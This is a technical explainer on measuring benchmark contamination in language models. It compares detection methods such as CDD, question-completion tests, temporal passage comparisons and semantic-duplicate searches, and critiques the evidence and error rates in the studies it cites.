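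Testers should also group items by the length of the reference answer and compare the models within each group. Otherwise, a benchmark with short answers could seem more contaminated than one with long answers, even if the model had memorised both equally well per token.

A low overlap at a high temperature doesn't show that a model is clean, since the model with 1,000 copies of MATH also scored like a clean one at a temperature of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a steep fall in the score as temperature rises could become a test for contamination. Their evidence comes from one benchmark and from models too small to solve many of its problems without having memorised them. A more capable model might depart from the memorised solution and still reach the right answer, so its overlap would fall while its accuracy stayed about the same.

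## Overlap tests when no clean version of the model exists

Outsiders rarely have a clean version of a released model, and often nobody does, because the developer trained the model only once. Without one, a tester can't directly measure how much overlap there would have been without contamination. Substitute tests estimate it from the model's other answers, a second prompt, other companies' models, or texts that appeared after training ended. Each relies on an assumption that a before-and-after comparison doesn't need.

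### Comparing a model's answers with each other

CDD, short for "contamination detection via output distribution", needs neither a clean model nor a reference answer. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that training on an item makes one answer so likely that repeated samples come out almost the same. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and generate one answer by greedy decoding.
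2. Sample 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8.
3. Count the token edits between each sample and the greedy answer, using at most the first 100 tokens.
4. Compute the share of samples that are close to the greedy answer, which the method calls peakedness.

In symbols,

peakedness = (number of samples within α × l edits of the greedy answer) / (number of samples),

where l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and α is 0.05. For answers of 100 tokens or more, a sample is close if it takes at most five edits to turn it into the greedy answer, which means an LCS similarity of at least 0.95. CDD labels the item as leaked if its peakedness is above 0.01. One close sample out of 50 gives 0.02, so a single near-copy is enough.

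Dong and colleagues considered measuring the distance to the reference answer, but chose the model's greedy answer because the model may have trained on a correct solution that differs from the reference.

Dong and colleagues tested CDD on 2,224 cases from four models of about 7 billion weights each, which they had fine-tuned with LoRA on either GSM8K or HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. The usual measure for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random seen item above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. CDD reached 76% on HumanEval and 85% on GSM8K, compared with 57% and 70% for the best of the other methods. With the fixed threshold, it labelled about 71% of cases correctly on both benchmarks. They published CDD together with TED, a method for correcting the scores of contaminated models.

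They also applied CDD to ChatGPT, with stricter settings that required more than 20% of the samples to be exact copies of the greedy answer. CDD flagged 24% of HumanEval for the June 2023 version and 41% for the November version. It flagged none of 90 easy programming problems newer than the model's training data. But ChatGPT solved only 6% to 8% of those problems, compared with 61% to 72% of HumanEval. A model that can't solve a problem will probably give a different wrong answer each time, so the newer problems don't show whether CDD would flag a clean model that knows the answer.

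### Why a confident model can look contaminated

CDD needs no clean model because it assumes that answers vary unless the model has memorised them. Dong and colleagues calculate that if each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling one particular 100-token answer is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. They conclude that repeated near-identical answers most likely come from memorisation.

The calculation doesn't support a threshold of 0.01. If each of 50 samples has a 0.6% chance of being an exact copy, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be, which is enough to flag the item. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 also makes likely tokens more likely. It raises a token's probability from 0.95 to at least 0.975, so each sample has about an 8% chance of being an exact copy, and at least one copy in 50 samples is almost certain. Near-copies also count, so the true chance of flagging the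 item is even higher.

A clean model can easily be this confident about a short function with one obvious implementation, or about the steps of a simple sum. CDD can't distinguish this confidence from memorisation. To see how often it flags such items wrongly, the tester would need to run it on new items that are equally easy for the model.

CDD can also fail in the other direction, when the model has trained on an item but still words its answers differently each time. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned small models of 70 to 410 million weights on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, repeating some items up to ten times in the training data. These are the accuracies for the largest model on GSM8K with ten copies of each item and three passes through the data:

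| Fine-tuning method | CDD | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 51% | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 92% | 100% |
| All weights | 96% | 100% |

After fine-tuning with rank 8, the model had learned GSM8K's format but gave different wrong answers to the same question. Its samples differed too much for CDD to detect the contamination, although the questions had become measurably more predictable to the model. CDD's accuracy exceeded 55% in only 7 of 27 combinations of dataset, fine-tuning method and number of copies, while perplexity's exceeded 55% in 26. Sela chose CDD's threshold using the test items themselves, which should have inflated its accuracy.

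The results don't apply directly to larger models, because the number of trainable weights probably matters more than the rank. At rank 8, Sela's largest model had about 0.8 million trainable weights, whereas a 7-billion-weight model would have about 4 million.

The evidence on reworded training data conflicts. Dong and colleagues found that CDD still worked after training on paraphrased items with alternative solutions. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DVD* that CDD and other common detectors were unreliable after training on reworded items. Their variants also changed names, settings and numbers, so the training solutions differed more from the solutions to the test questions. This may explain the disagreement, since the model would have had no single memorised text to reproduce.

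### Completing a question from its beginning

Another approach is to give the model the first part of a benchmark question and compare its continuation with the real ending, usually by exact match or ROUGE-L. Some endings are easy to guess, so the test needs an estimate of how well a clean model would do.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, got this estimate from a second prompt. In their "guided" prompt, they named the dataset and the part of it (such as the test set), and asked the model to complete the item exactly as it appeared there. In their "general" prompt, they asked for a completion without naming the dataset. They took significantly higher overlap with the guided prompt, on ten random items, as a sign of contamination. For GPT-4 on the test set of AG News, a collection of news articles, ROUGE-L was 0.16 with the general prompt and 0.37 with the guided one.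 On the test set of Yelp reviews, the scores were 0.15 and 0.16.

Comparing completions from prompts with and without the dataset's name assumes that the name helps only a model that has memorised the dataset's items, but the name can also tell the model what sort of text to write. One of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples comes from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its opening text describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." GPT-4 completed the item correctly with "The cat waited at the top." The second sentence in WNLI typically replaces a pronoun from the first with a noun, so a model that knew only this pattern could have written the same thing. The prompts also differ in their instructions, since only the guided prompt, which names the dataset, asks for an exact copy.

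The ROUGE-L comparison matched human judgements on 13 of 14 dataset parts for GPT-4, but on only 7 of 14 for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 instead looked for copies among the guided completions, its judgements matched on 14 parts for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5. These figures measure agreement with people who read the completions. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the actual training data. As a partial check, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one training item exactly from each dataset.

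### Qwen and the MATH problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used other models and newer questions as controls. They wanted to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, while Meta's Llama models mostly didn't.

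They gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question and used greedy decoding to generate the rest. The table shows ROUGE-L, followed by the share of endings that matched exactly. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and LiveMathBench here is a set of 100 problems released in May 2025, after the models:

| Model | Questions | First 40% given | First 60% given | First 80% given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
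| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 0.69 / 39.2% | 0.78 / 54.6% | 0.81 / 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 0.50 / 8.2% | 0.61 / 21.2% | 0.66 / 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 0.32 / 0.6% | 0.41 / 3.8% | 0.48 / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.30 / 0% | 0.33 / 0% | 0.43 / 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.28 / 0% | 0.33 / 0% | 0.41 / 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.27 / 0% | 0.32 / 0% | 0.36 / 5.0% |

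Neither control would be convincing alone, because Llama might just be worse at predicting mathematical text and the newer questions might be harder to predict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B beats Llama by 51 percentage points on MATH-500 when given 60% of the question, but only matches it on LiveMathBench. Greater skill at predicting mathematics should have helped on both, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 questions.

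On LiveMathBench, models reach a ROUGE-L of 0.33 with no exact copies, on questions they could not have seen, so a score of that size is not enough to show partial recall.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeats the test on more models and adds SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control outside mathematics. Qwen's advantage mostly disappeared on SimpleQA, so it probably didn't come from a general ability to complete questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the work to Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning with incorrect rewards made that model better at completing some benchmark questions but had no significant effect on Llama or OLMo, an open model from another developer.

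### How much text is left to complete

The completion test works badly when only a few words are missing. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on MATH-500, counting a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached that score on 31.5% of the problems with 8 words or fewer left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Cutting the questions at 60% left 8 words or fewer in 36% of the problems.

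To see how often the test gives false alarms, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. None of the models could have seen the 2026 problems, although three of them might have seen those from 2025. When given 40% or 60% of the question, no model completed any problem exactly. When given 80%, the models produced exact matches in 8.6% of all cases and in 6.2% of cases on the 2026 problems. AIME questions often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that is left to complete when 80% of the question is given.

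These findings weaken Wu and colleagues' results from prompts containing 80% of the question, but not their main result, which used 60% and exact matching. They also suggest a better control, in which a high score counts as specific to a model only if models from other families have a median ROUGE-L below 0.5 on the same problem. When Anand applied this control with 60% of the question given, the share of MATH-500 counted as memorised fell from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3.

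Other models can stand in for a clean one only if they haven't memorised the same text. If every developer has trained on a widely copied question, all the models may complete it, and the ending would count as predictable rather than memorised under Anand's rule. The rule is therefore better at detecting text that only one model family has memorised than contamination shared across the industry.

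Later training can also hide what a model memorised earlier. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, while a version trained further completed only 7.4%. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a stronger model's outputs, and Anand found that the resulting model completed 2.6% exactly, compared with the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues reported for the original. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning can conceal contamination from other detectors too.

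After the further training, the models probably still retain some of what they learned from those questions, but no longer treat the start of a question as text to continue. Testers should therefore use the base model, before any chat training, when they can. Commercial models are usually available only in their final form.

### Recalling the question and recalling the answer

Completing a question shows that the model has memorised it, but is only weak evidence that the model has memorised the answer. Problems can appear online without solutions, in exam papers and on forums. A model trained on such a page could recite the question but would still have to solve it.

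Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the right final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given the first 60% of each question, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. On LiveMathBench, it answered only 2% correctly when given the first 60%. But the correct answers may not have come from memory, because a model that can reconstruct the question can then solve it.

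A rough calculation shows how much this could account for. The model answered 72.2% of the complete questions correctly and reconstructed 54.6% of them exactly from the first 60% of their text. If it had solved the reconstructed questions at its usual rate and solved no others, it would have answered about 39% correctly. Questions it reconstructed with harmless differences in wording may explain part of the remaining gap of about 14 points. The model may also have solved familiar questions more often than the rest, whether or not it remembered their answers.

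The comparison with Llama is less useful here. Wu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2.4% correctly from the first 60%, but it answered only 1.6% correctly when given the full question. In this setup the base model could hardly answer anything, so its low score isn't evidence that it hadn't memorised the answers. The instruction-tuned versions make a fairer comparison:

| Model | Full question | First 60% | First 40% |
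| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 31.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

Qwen still scores about twice as high as the other model when given part of the question, but it also scores much higher when given all of it, so a comparison of these two models alone would be weak evidence of contamination.

A more direct test of recall would be to give the model the full question and compare its solution with the benchmark's. This can still miss solutions memorised from other sources. Some of the Qwen answers that Wu and colleagues inspected contained Python code, which MATH's reference solutions don't use. If the model learned those answers elsewhere, they could have little overlap with the reference solutions.

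Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, instead kept only the last seven words of each question and checked whether the model could still choose the right option. For each of eight combinations of model and benchmark, they took 600 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and trained it on half of them. The test's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 51% to 71%. Labelling all 600 questions as leaked would score 67%, and the test beat that in only four of the eight cases.

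Asking the models to write out the answer options worked much better in the same experiment, with F1 scores of 82% to 100%. A model can pick the right letter out of four by luck or from clues in the options, but it is unlikely to guess an option's wording. However, the models had been trained on the leaked questions ten times just before the test, which makes verbatim recall unusually easy.

### Arithmetic that nobody has seen

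Wu and colleagues still had to rule out the possibility that random rewards worked on Qwen because it was good at mathematics. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. A model can't have memorised this test set because the expressions are random.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers soon made the model much worse. This fits the view that random rewards had helped Qwen recall MATH-500 rather than reason better.

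But besides being new, the generated arithmetic problems require different skills from MATH-500, because the model has to work out long decimals rather than solve competition problems in words. Wu and colleagues also changed the reward to give partial credit for numbers close to the right answer, because the model almost never got an exact match. New competition problems with the same format and rewards would have been a closer control, though they are harder to generate automatically.

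Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. With random rewards, ROUGE-L between the two sets of answers was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the generated problems. They take the higher figure as further evidence of contamination. This is consistent with the earlier point that contamination lowers before-after overlap, because here the suspected contamination happened before both sets of answers. If the model had already memorised a solution, further training might leave it largely unchanged.

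High before-after overlap has simpler possible explanations, though. Training may have changed the MATH-500 answers less, or solutions to word problems may share more ordinary phrasing than long calculations do. Without uncontaminated word problems for comparison, the overlap of 0.60 adds little to the evidence from question completion.

### Older passages against newer ones

The tester can also compare how well one model continues older and newer text. If it continues passages written before its training ended much more accurately than similar passages written afterwards, it has probably memorised some of the older ones. The newer passages take the place of the clean model. This assumes that both sets would be equally easy to continue without memorisation.

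Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried this on six models with the LCS. They took passages of about 500 characters from about 100 scientific papers on arXiv from late 2020 and about 100 from November 2024 to April 2025. They also used about 200 Wikipedia articles, each in a version from December 2020 and another from April 2025. They gave each model the title and the first part of a passage and asked for the rest, which was about 37 tokens long, at a temperature of 0. These are the average LCS lengths, rounded to whole tokens:

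| Model | arXiv, older | arXiv, newer | Wikipedia, older | Wikipedia, newer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

On arXiv, the older passages had only about one more matching token on average than the newer ones. On Wikipedia, the averages over the six models were the same for both. Unrelated English texts might also share roughly six or seven matching tokens out of 37.

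Janicki and colleagues classified a passage as seen if the LCS reached 20 tokens, and reported AUROCs between 49.8% and 51.6%. They calculated the AUROC after applying the threshold, so these figures don't prove that the LCS contains no information. On arXiv, five of the six models never reached 20 tokens on any passage, old or new, so their AUROC had to be exactly 50%. Ranking the passages by their LCS might have given a somewhat higher AUROC, since all six models had a higher average LCS on the older papers. But the difference was only one token, so the LCS would probably still be a poor detector.

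The labels are uncertain too. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the older passages were in the training data, and any that weren't would make the difference smaller. The newer Wikipedia passages come from later versions of the same articles, so they may contain sentences that were in the training data.

Even if all the older passages were in the training data, most had probably appeared only a few times. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 8 billion weights showed almost no extra overlap after training on eight copies of a passage. The LCS test may therefore work for a benchmark with hundreds of copies online, even though it fails for a paragraph from the results section of an ordinary paper.

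Refusals also complicate these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined the original request for verbatim text and offered a summary instead, so Janicki and colleagues had to use a prompt designed to get around the refusal. A model like this may score low because it was trained not to recite text, even if it has memorised the text.

### Choosing between the tests

All three kinds of test need only the model's text, but they differ in cost and in what else the tester must have:

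|  | Comparing samples (CDD) | Completing a question | Comparing older and newer passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What replaces the clean model | The assumption that answers vary unless memorised | Other models, newer questions or a second prompt | Passages from after training ended |
| Access | Generated text and control of the temperature | Generated text, preferably from a base model | Generated text and the date when training data ended |
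| Answers per item | 51 | 1, or 2 with guided prompting | 1 |
| What a high score means | The model words its answer almost the same way each time | The model can reproduce the wording of the question | The model can reproduce the wording of the passage |
| Main failure | It flags confident clean answers and misses contamination that leaves answers varied | Short endings are easy to guess, and later training can hide recall | Models rarely recite passages that they saw only a few times |

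For a benchmark of 500 questions, CDD requires 25,500 answers, whereas completing each question once requires 500. The money saved would be better spent running the completion test on several other models and on newer questions, the two controls that made Wu and colleagues' result convincing. CDD is more useful when the questions are too short to cut, or when the tester suspects the model memorised a solution other than the benchmark's.

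## Matching text without memorisation, and memorisation without matching text

All the tests described so far treat matching text as a sign of memorisation. But a model can match a reference answer it has never seen, because the answer has only one natural wording or because the question supplies most of the words. A model can also learn a benchmark's answers from training text that shares almost no wording with them, and an overlap test will then probably miss the contamination.

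### Answers with one natural form

Suppose a benchmark asks for a Python function that starts with `def is_even(n):` and returns whether n is even. The reference answer is:

`def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0`

When the reference answer is predictable, most capable models will write it exactly and get an LCS similarity of 1. Suppose a clean model writes it 90% of the time and a model that has memorised it writes it every time. A perfect match then multiplies the odds of memorisation by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A tester who gave memorisation a 50% chance before seeing the answer should now give it about 53%. If the reference were a 50-word explanation that a clean model would reproduce one time in a million, the same score would multiply the odds by up to a million.

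Near-perfect scores are even easier to get. Some programmers would end the function with `return not n % 2` instead. Ignoring spaces, both versions have 26 characters and share 23 of them in order, for a score of 0.88. Of those 23 characters, 14 come from the question. A wrong version that ends in `== 1` scores 25/26, or 0.96.

Standard derivations can also match the reference text without memorisation. A model that solves 2x + 3 = 11 will probably write 2x = 8 and then x = 4, as a textbook would. Scoring each answer against the references for other questions gives the chance level of overlap, but it doesn't measure how similar two independent solutions to the same problem would be.

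When a clean model's answer already matches the reference, the item rarely causes a false alarm in a before-and-after comparison. It can't reveal memorisation either, since a score of 1 can't rise. A benchmark full of short functions could therefore seem resistant to contamination, so the tester should report items with high clean scores separately. Without a clean model, the best substitute is to check whether several unrelated models write the same answer.

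An answer that repeats the question can also raise the score. Take the invented question "What is the main function of red blood cells in the human body?" and these answers:

| Text | Wording | LCS similarity (words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | The main function of red blood cells in the human body is to carry oxygen. | |
| Wrong answer | The main function of red blood cells in the human body is to fight infection. | 13/15 = 0.87 |
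| Right answer | They carry oxygen. | 2/15 = 0.13 |

If fine-tuning teaches a model to restate the question first, its overlap will rise on every item whose reference answer does the same. Testing on held-out items would reveal this effect, but it is simpler to delete the restated question from both texts before scoring, which leaves "carry oxygen" to compare with "fight infection".

### Fixed phrases and predictable patterns

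Long matches are usually better evidence of memorisation than short ones, but some long texts are predictable too. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained new models from scratch.

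The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. They had probably learned most of these from near-copies, because the researchers had deleted only exact copies. The researchers searched for near-copies of a random sample of the completed passages and found some for every one. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1% of the passages. Those were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

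*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. A model may well have memorised a licence, but reciting it is not evidence that the model trained on a particular benchmark that includes it.

For completion tests, Anand suggests leaving at least 15 words for the model to fill in. This removes many lucky guesses, but it doesn't help with licence text or counting sequences, which can continue for pages.

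### Why one letter is not enough

If a multiple-choice benchmark's reference answer is a single letter and the model replies with one letter, LCS similarity is either 1 or 0, so average similarity equals accuracy. A model that guesses among four options matches 25% of the time, and an uncontaminated model that knows the subject matches far more often. Fine-tuning could raise the score through memorisation or better knowledge, and a one-letter answer has no wording to help distinguish them.

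Repeating an item with its options reordered provides more evidence. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, gives a model the four options without the question, in eight shuffled orders. A model that guesses has a 2.7% chance of picking the right option at least five times. The model was right all eight times on 1,419 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This doesn't prove memorisation, because the wording of the options can give the answer away.

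### A low threshold: wrong options in MMLU

Researchers often use a threshold on an overlap score to decide whether a model has seen an item. Fu and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that seen items score at or above the threshold and unseen items score below it. Two studies from 2026 show what can go wrong when nobody checks that assumption.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) gave six models two tests on 513 MMLU questions. In the first, they hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write the missing text. They counted a reply as a match if at least half the tokens overlapped. In the second, they hid the longest content word in the question and counted only an exact match. They flagged a question if either test produced a match.

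| Model | Flagged by either test | Question word recovered | Half of the option's tokens | Option recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
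| Average | 72.5% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 14.2% |

Reddy and Karmakar compare these results with random baselines of about 5% for recovering half of an option's tokens and about 0% for either kind of exact match. They conclude that the models have memorised the vast majority of the questions.

That conclusion holds only if a clean model does no better than the random baselines, but a clean language model doesn't guess at random. Some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true, and the options are the four combinations of true and false. Anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth. In another question, the visible options might be "an increase in supply", "a decrease in supply" and "an increase in demand", and the hidden one "a decrease in demand". Even the wrong guess "a decrease in price" contains three of the hidden option's four words, which is enough for a match.

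The baseline for the hidden question word is even less accurate: about 0.002%, the chance of drawing the right word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. But if the question is "What is the ___ formula for water?", most people would say "chemical". For GPT-4o, 35 of the total 73 percentage points come from questions that this test flagged and the first test did not.

DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a scoring problem than a kind of memorisation. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the model stored the ideas behind the questions without the exact wording. But in another of their experiments it scored only 29% on MMLU, whereas DeepSeek reported about 91% for the same model. The scoring program may have used the model's long reasoning instead of its final answer. A long text can easily contain half the words of a short option, but it will never match the option exactly.

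Reddy and Karmakar's web search, which looked for each question's wording and its correct answer, flagged only 13.8% of the questions. They attribute the gap between the two methods to memorised text that the search missed, but false alarms by the other method would produce the same gap. Science and technology subjects rank first under both methods, but this only weakly supports their view, because the options in those subjects may also be easier to guess.

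The missing control is a set of new questions in the same format. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a stricter version of the test. Islam and colleagues hid wrong options in newly written questions on machine learning and finance, used only short options, and required an exact match. This version is closer to the original test in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, 2023), which also looks for the exact missing option. Three frontier models still recovered a small share of the hidden options, which Islam and colleagues attribute to guessable patterns.

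The models recovered far more options from existing benchmarks than from the new questions. This difference is better evidence of contamination than a comparison with random guessing, but only if the old and new options are equally predictable. The new questions were deliberately hard, so their wrong options may have been harder to guess.

### A high threshold: missing sentences in stories

Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages and asked 20 open models to fill the 9,142 gaps. The texts were public, so the models might have memorised some of them. Only 1,624 of 1,279,880 responses (0.13%) had a ROUGE score above 0.8 against the missing text, and the highest rate for any model was 0.30%. Hossain and colleagues infer from this low overlap that direct reproduction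 of training text was not a main driver of their results, though they say that more rigorous tests would give stronger guarantees.

This inference holds only if a model that had memorised a passage would usually score above 0.8, and two features of the experiment make that less likely. The models were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so they could depart from a memorised sentence by chance. They were also instruction-tuned, and such models may recite less memorised text than base models.

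The length of the response also affects the score. If the score is the usual F1, a response that recites all of the missing text and then adds the same amount of new text scores only 2/3. A response that contains all of the missing text scores above 0.8 only if it is less than 1.5 times as long as that text.

The share of high-scoring responses also doesn't show how many passages the models recited. Each gap received 140 responses from different models and prompts, so the 1,624 high scores could come from as few as 12 gaps or as many as 1,624, which is 18% of the benchmark.

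The result is still good evidence that near-verbatim copying was rare in these responses, and only a lot of copying would change the average scores much. The result is much weaker evidence that the models hadn't memorised the texts. A useful check would be to fine-tune one model on some of the passages and see how often its responses score above 0.8 under the same settings.

### From flagged items to memorised items

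Both inferences depend on the test's error rates. Let s be the share of items that the model has memorised, t the share of memorised items that the test flags, and f the share of other items that it flags. Then:

flagged share = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Rearranging gives:

s = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

The table shows what the two results would imply under different assumptions. The error rates are invented, except for the 5% baseline in the first row.

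| Result | Memorised items flagged (t) | Other items flagged (f) | Implied memorised share (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, 72.5% flagged | 100% | 5% | 71% |
| MMLU, 72.5% flagged | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| MMLU, 72.5% flagged | 100% | 70% | 8% |
| Stories, 0.13% flagged | 100% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Stories, 0.13% flagged | 10% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Stories, 0.13% flagged | 1% | 0% | 13% |

For MMLU the answer depends mostly on false alarms, which new questions can measure. For the stories it depends mostly on misses, which require a model with known training data. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. (For the stories, the table gives the share of responses affected, not the share of passages.)

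### Finding duplicates that share no wording

The test also misses cases where the model trained on a benchmark problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training item a semantic duplicate if it states the same task as a benchmark item, states a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key insight. In one of their examples, the problem asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the function in the training text calls itself on each inner list, so the two programs share little code.

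They searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces. The search covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. It had three steps:

1. Convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the training texts whose vectors are closest to each benchmark item's.
2. Have a language model judge whether up to 100 close matches from each training dataset are duplicates.
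3. Have a stronger model check the pairs that the first one accepted.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of CodeForces problems. Such figures are sensitive to small error rates. If the judges wrongly accepted just 1.4% of pairs, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce a false duplicate for 76% of problems. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second judge. But the first judge also missed 30% of one common kind of CodeForces duplicate, and they did not search most of the pretraining data, so the true figure could be higher.

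Ordinary string filters caught few of these pairs. Matching 50-character strings, as GPT-4's developers did, would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, combined, would have removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

### What training on duplicates does to accuracy

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of half of each benchmark's items and tested it on the original items in both halves. They used MBPP and two reasoning benchmarks: murder mysteries from MuSR and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. Some models trained on exact copies and others on semantic duplicates written for the experiment. For MuSR, a language model wrote a new story around the same clues. For ZebraLogic, it paraphrased the puzzle. For MBPP, it reworded the task and wrote a different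 solution. A further group trained on the closest texts in Olmo's data that weren't duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with seen items before unseen ones where there are two figures:

| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
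| Similar texts, not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, rewritten stories raised accuracy by about 20 points, almost as much as exact copies did. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made little difference, but the baseline was already contaminated because Olmo's training data included about half of the test set. On MBPP, paraphrases raised accuracy by 9 points on seen items and 7 on unseen ones, but the standard errors are about 3.4 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

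A second experiment diluted the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 general examples, of which they replaced 500 with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR problems. Other models had four exact copies of each problem instead, and a clean group had neither. After ten passes through the data, these were the gains over the clean group, in percentage points:

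| Model | Rewritten, seen items | Rewritten, unseen items | Exact copies, unseen items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +11.7 |

The Qwen results are more convincing than the Olmo results. After five passes, the contaminated and clean versions of Olmo scored about the same on unseen items, and part of the later gap came from the clean version getting worse.

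The researchers describe a rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples as realistic because it matches their estimate for MBPP in Olmo's data. But they used that rate for each of the 125 problems, so duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Olmo's data also contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that reworded items can raise scores substantially, but it does not measure how much they have raised the scores of released models.

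### Why string overlap misses this training

A model that memorises a reworded answer can score lower than it did before contamination, because training makes the reworded text more likely, not the benchmark's wording. In the earlier arithmetic example, the reference was "add the two numbers then divide by three", and the clean model's answer scored 0.375. Suppose the training data instead had "take one third of the total", and the contaminated model reproduces it exactly. Its answer shares only "the" with the eight-word reference, so its score falls to 1/8, or 0.125.

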